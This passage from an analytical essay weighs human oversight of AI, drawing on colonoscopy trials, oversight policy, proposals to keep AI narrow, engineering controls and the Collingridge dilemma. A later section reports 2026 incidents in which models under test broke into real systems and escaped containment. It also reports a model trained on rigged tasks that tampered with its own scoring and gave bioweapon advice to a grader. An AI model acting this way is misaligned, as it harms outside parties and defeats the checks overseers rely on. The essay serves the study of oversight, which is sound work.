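A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

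| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

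The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months studied, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight, though, because overseers normally keep using the system they oversee.

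Training with AI may even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with such software later did better on their own than doctors who learned without it. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

### Green's criticism

Green's main objection to oversight rules is that they can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, for reasons like those in the experiments on automation bias. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend a program on its merits can point to the official who has the last word. If the program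 then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

The Arizona crash shows how blame can shift to the person overseeing a system. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Yet investigators had also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their inattention. Doctors may face a similar problem, as Sánchez explains, because they could be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a correct one. Sánchez adds that patients in England have begun to bring negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor in their care.

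One reply is that the first flaw Green identifies applies to how agencies usually arrange oversight. Most of the evidence for it concerns approvers who see the machine's answer before they form their own, and MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD show that other arrangements can work. His claim that oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable is also hard to test, because a survey of policies can't show which programs agencies would have dropped if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer. Some programs would probably have gone ahead without one.

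People also have reasons other than accuracy for wanting a human decision-maker. Someone who has lost her disability benefit may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision. This right of appeal is worth having even if the official is wrong as often as the program. It doesn't require an official to approve every decision, since the agency can have one hear the cases of people who ask.

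Green would still let agencies use human oversight, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review this case before the agency goes ahead. This seems right, and it also addresses the problem of blame, because the agency would have publicly claimed that its officials could oversee the algorithm. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors in practice.

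### When oversight works

An approver is most useful when she is better at the task than the system, or knows something relevant that the system can't access. She also needs enough time, the authority to refuse, and answers that are easier to check than to produce. Sánchez suggests this last condition may explain why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 isn't a narrow system, but its conclusions would be just as hard to check if it were. The trial didn't test Sánchez's explanation, which remains a guess.

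It helps if the approver commits to an answer before she sees the system's. This takes time, so it makes most sense for decisions where an error would have serious consequences.

To find out whether its approvers help, an organisation can measure the system's error rate, the share of errors the approvers catch and the share of correct decisions they override. The overall override rate is easy to measure but ambiguous. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero could mean that the staff approve everything without looking or that the system is very good. A better method is to insert cases with known answers, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to see whether the screeners notice.

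If a system makes too few errors for the people approving its results to correct usefully, they would do more good as auditors. A program that looks for diabetic eye disease has already been tried without a specialist checking each result. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it identified 87% of those who had the disease and cleared 91% of those who didn't. Auditors of such a program have to test it on local patients before anyone relies on it, and then keep comparing its results with what doctors later find, separately for different groups of patients. They also need the power to switch it off, as Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alarm. Hospitals need doctors who can take over when that happens, so some doctors should regularly practise without the program.

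Monitoring is the hardest of the three jobs to do well, because people can't stay attentive for hours. It is reasonable when the system can raise a reliable alarm, the monitor has time to react, and stopping is safe, as it usually is for a factory robot but not for a car in the fast lane.

All of these checks need a task that stays the same long enough to measure performance, and answers that somebody can later confirm. Narrow systems usually have both, which is a large part of why they are easier to oversee than agents that take on whatever work people give them.

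## Should AI be kept narrow so that people can oversee it?

Broad AI systems need oversight more than narrow ones because they can cause more kinds of harm, but they are also harder for people to oversee. An agent that both repairs software and negotiates with suppliers, for example, is much harder to audit than a program that only reads eye scans. Some people conclude that AI should stay narrow, or at least stay a tool.

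### Why breadth makes oversight harder

Suppose a system fails at a task once in 1,000 cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $0.999^n$, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 tests. So an auditor who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For a system that does 1,000 kinds of work, she would need about three million tests, unless she could infer its reliability at one kind from its success at others. That inference usually works for people, but she can't rely on it for language models, which may do well at one task and badly at a similar one.

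Having people review each result also limits how much AI can speed up work. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that if a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement in the machine can make decisions more than twice as fast. At Anthropic, where daily code output has grown about eightfold since 2024, someone who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would now need her whole working day to do it with the same care.

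Anthropic also reached this limit when checking its training tasks. Developers train agents on many automatically scored practice tasks, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring is flawed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that software flagged suspicious tasks and a person then ruled on each one. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, during which it found problems in more than 10% of them. Reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

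### Proposals to hold AI back

Vinge recounts that by 1993 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was arguing that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that AI should be developed as a collection of separate services. One service might design a circuit and another might test it, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Other services would develop new ones. Together they could do whatever people expect of a superintelligence, but none would need long-term goals, and people could inspect what passed between them.

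However, somebody could easily connect such services into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build safe AGIs could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents, whether or not the safe ones were made of tools. It also quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". His proposal is a good reason to think that people could have most of the benefits without a general agent, but it doesn't stop anyone from building one.

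The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the law should stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He says the danger comes from the combination, so developers should be free to build systems with one or two of these traits. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that come close to combining all three. He would also cap computing power at $10^{27}$ operations to train a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second to run one.

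A fixed cap gets weaker as software improves. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used, after three years a developer can do with $10^{27}$ operations what would once have taken 27 times as many. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would give them more companies and universities to watch.

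Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would give up autonomy and keep the other two. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One proposes theories to explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories by their probability. The system would have no goals and take no actions.

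Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guard on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action does harm, and would block the action if that chance was above some threshold. Suppose it gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and only the least likely one predicts harm, with a chance of 50%. The action is safe according to the most likely theory, but the risk averaged over all three is 5%, so a guard with a threshold of 1% would block it.

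But small risks add up. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. The guard would therefore need a very low threshold and very accurate estimates of rare events, and it would block many harmless actions too. Using the system only to answer questions doesn't remove the danger. Gwern mentions the objection that an answer may leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan too favourably, and adds that people check a tool less the more they trust it.

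The Scientist AI would not be narrow, since it would have to know about chemistry, law and much else. A stock-trading program is narrow but acts entirely by itself. Anyone who wants to "keep AI narrow" should therefore say whether they mean restricting what a system knows about or what it may do.

### Would restricted systems lose?

Vinge thought that no such restriction could last. He argued that every advance in automation brings so large an economic or military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it could do a year of planning in about half a minute of their time. He didn't expect built-in rules to work either, because rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competitors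 would choose the more dangerous kind.

Gwern adds that people mostly want results, and tools give them only advice. A map program calculates the best route and displays it, while an agent calculates the route and drives. Only the last step differs, so turning the tool into an agent is easy and saves the user time. The human's role can also shrink gradually, as it did in chess tournaments where people played with computer help. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves. Later they mainly chose among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007, Gwern says, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the opposing team's human.

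Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can decide which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think. An agent can always choose just to answer the question, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool. Large language models have since weakened this part of the argument, because they gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no actions. But developers can easily turn such a model into an agent, so this doesn't help people who want AI to stay a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training for harder problems tends to make models behave more like agents, even if their makers would prefer something docile.

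Competition might still favour specialised AI systems. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this because limited resources achieve more when focused on one task. But a specialised system can also be an agent, so their argument is no reason to expect AI to be less autonomous.

The argument from competition also holds only if customers and governments don't punish recklessness. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Because officials took away Cruise's licence, the comparison is better evidence that rules can change which company wins than that the market rewards safety on its own. Narayanan and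 Kapoor accept that recklessness was punished partly because everyone can see who caused a car crash. They think social media companies have been harder to discipline because people disagree about which harms their products cause.

Nuclear power is a counterexample to Vinge's claim about bans. It gave countries an economic advantage, yet public fear held it back in many of them, even though other countries went on using it. Countries that gave it up lost some cheap electricity but didn't expect anyone to conquer them as a result. If governments come to see AI as the key to military power, they will be less willing to give it up.

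### Ordinary controls for broad systems

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people need to keep AI narrow. They say what matters is a system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and that organisations can limit this power however capable the system becomes. They also reject having a person approve every action. They argue that in most settings, the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or the firm loses to a competitor with a less safe system.

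They would borrow controls from other kinds of engineering instead:

- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software watches for unexpected behaviour and calls a person when it finds some.
- A circuit breaker stops the system when a measurement passes a set limit, and a fail-safe puts it in a harmless state if it malfunctions.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its current task requires.
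- Designers make actions reversible wherever they can, so that a person can undo a mistake.

For attacks that get through anyway, they rely on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. A bank can't stop criminals from using AI to write convincing emails, for example, but it can filter incoming mail and limit what a clerk can do after being fooled. These defences work the same way whether a person, a narrow program or a general agent wrote the email.

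Their optimism rests partly on the doubtful claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. They treat chess as an exception because speed matters so much there. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when AI alone did better than people alone, it also did better on average than people working with AI. If that also holds for control, adding a person to a team of very capable systems won't always improve its decisions.

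The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but not of safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they report his objection that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers didn't expect, so governments may have to block some products from release. They reply that rivals can match the leading models within months, and that governments could prevent this only by controlling more and more research. A delay of a few months would be useful mainly because it would give hospitals, schools and power companies time to strengthen their defences.

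That is a fair argument against relying on restrictions alone. But resilience depends on many organisations doing their part, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government isn't known for coordinating them well. They also accept that slow adoption, which protects jobs, doesn't hold back attackers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes their more basic assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

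### The incidents of 2026

By early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models under test entered real computer systems without authorisation, because an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta had a similar incident with a model in development. OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly sealed environment. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access but took unauthorised actions.

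The companies responded by pausing some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own hacking tests. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks, while OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. So people could still stop the systems, at least for a while and with delays the companies were willing to accept, but they did so only after the agents had reached other people's computers.

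The systems involved in the incidents weren't narrow, so the incidents don't refute Baum's 2018 claim that narrow AI stays under human control, but an older case does. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in software that could only trade. Gwern says such disasters aren't surprising, because a high-speed trading firm can't have many people in the loop.

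| System | Breadth | Acts without approval | Access to the outside world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | narrow | yes, on a Go board | none | loses some games it should win |
| Knight Capital's software | narrow | yes | the stock market | heavy losses in under an hour |
| A chatbot without tools | broad | no | only through its users | sometimes bad advice |
| Claude in Anthropic's three cases | broad | yes | the internet, by mistake | entered real systems |

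In these four examples, autonomy combined with access predicts loss of control, and breadth does not. A program that was good only at breaking into computers might well have done as much damage as Claude if it had the same freedom and the same connection. The computer worms of the early internet were much simpler and did more, causing billions of dollars of damage without any AI.

Poor containment explains some of the incidents better than others. Anthropic blames its own partly on a failure of operational security. It relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, with no second barrier if it wasn't. The model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. But OpenAI's environment was meant to be sealed, and the models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Better containment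 would have helped there too, but only if it had allowed for how good the models were at finding flaws.

Anthropic also blames the models. It says they seem to have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic wrote this before finishing its investigation, and hadn't established how far the models knew what they were doing.

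Breadth probably made this second problem worse. To study it, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of Anthropic's released models that went through the hacking simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic was studying its own products and the consequences were simulated, but the results suggest that a general agent may carry a bad habit from one kind of work to all the others. A narrow system such as a Go program doesn't pose this danger, because a bad habit can only affect how it plays Go.

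An auditor would then have to look for the habit far from where it began. Anthropic later admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a task that a model can't solve without going beyond its instructions.

The incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because Anthropic's defences are ordinary security engineering. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default and reduced the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems, but it overlooked tests run by outside firms. After the incidents, it added software that halts a suspicious action during a test and alerts a person. The incidents also count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings long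 before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. These agents affected the outside world while they were still being tested.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best argument for keeping the power to stop general AI, if nobody can foresee what it will do to society, comes from David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission of the early twentieth century that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

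Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct cheaply, and to look hard for signs that they need correcting. Applied to AI, this requires two premises about cost. Some mistakes have to be far more expensive to put right later than to stop early, and keeping the power to stop has to be fairly cheap. Roughly, that power is worth its cost $k$ if

$$p \times q \times H > k$$

where $p$ is the chance that a serious harm develops, $q$ is the chance that people notice it in time and act, and $H$ is how much they save by stopping early.

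For illustration, suppose $p$ is 5%, $q$ is 40% and $H$ is 1,000 units of damage. Keeping the power to stop is then worth up to 20 units. If people could repair nearly all of the damage later, so that stopping early saved only 100 units, it would be worth no more than 2. The argument therefore depends mostly on the damage being irreversible. It also fails if $q$ is close to zero, because people won't use an emergency stop if they don't notice the emergency.

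A ban on general AI doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm, so if everyone obeyed it, it would be worth up to $0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 50$ in this example. But people would lose far more under a ban than under a power to stop, because they would give up whatever good the systems might have done. A society can recover from a delay in finding a cure, but some patients will have died in the meantime. If the loss from the ban were 200, it would be worthwhile only if $p$ were above 20%.

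Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers in the formula. They say estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are personal judgements with no real basis, since there is no record of similar events and no precise model. Without sound estimates, a ban is hard to justify, because its downsides are large and fairly certain. The objection matters less for a precaution with small downsides, which people can justify without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

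Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency controls on AI would become a lasting expansion of government power. They mention that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. But they also describe how American courts and officials eventually rolled back restrictions on encryption software. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would fit Collingridge's advice better than one with no end date.

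The dilemma is a reason to start preparing oversight early. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists, because they would need years to build the institutions that could oversee it. Experts have to learn the work, inspectors need legal access, and somebody has to practise shutting a system down. People can do all of this without knowing what the systems will do.

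It doesn't follow that AI should stay narrow. A company can switch off a general model in its own data centres, as long as it still controls them and its customers can manage without the model. But it can't take back even a narrow model once it has published the weights. Collingridge's argument therefore supports special caution about releasing weights, letting agents run where nobody can reach them, and dismissing the staff who could take over from the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because these spread power more widely, but they say governments should pursue this cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course will be difficult once the weights are public.

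### Outside evaluators

A company that decides for itself when to stop has a conflict of interest. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that each new ability can help to justify more investment, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, addressed this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, checking whether the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and examining models during training. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government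 help where necessary. Third, he wanted cooperation with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be much harder. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that their access is to be permanent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. This is some evidence against Vinge, since a competitor promised to copy a precaution instead of exploiting it. But letting in a few evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead of several months, so the promise doesn't show what either company would do if safety required a much larger one.

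These evaluators could see much more than a customer or government inspector who tests the finished product. If they had been at Anthropic in the spring, they could have learned about the backlog of unchecked training tasks months before the company published it. But they could only look and report, so the company would still decide whether to stop. Amodei had gone further in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

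*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum for any effective law. Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the voluntary steps, which is to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. He thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, and that the company's own effort to compete in building superintelligence encourages others to build it faster.

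A handful of evaluators can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so they will face the same limits as a company's own reviewers. They could make better use of their time by testing the company's controls, for example by slipping flawed tasks into the training set and publishing the share that the company's staff and software catch.
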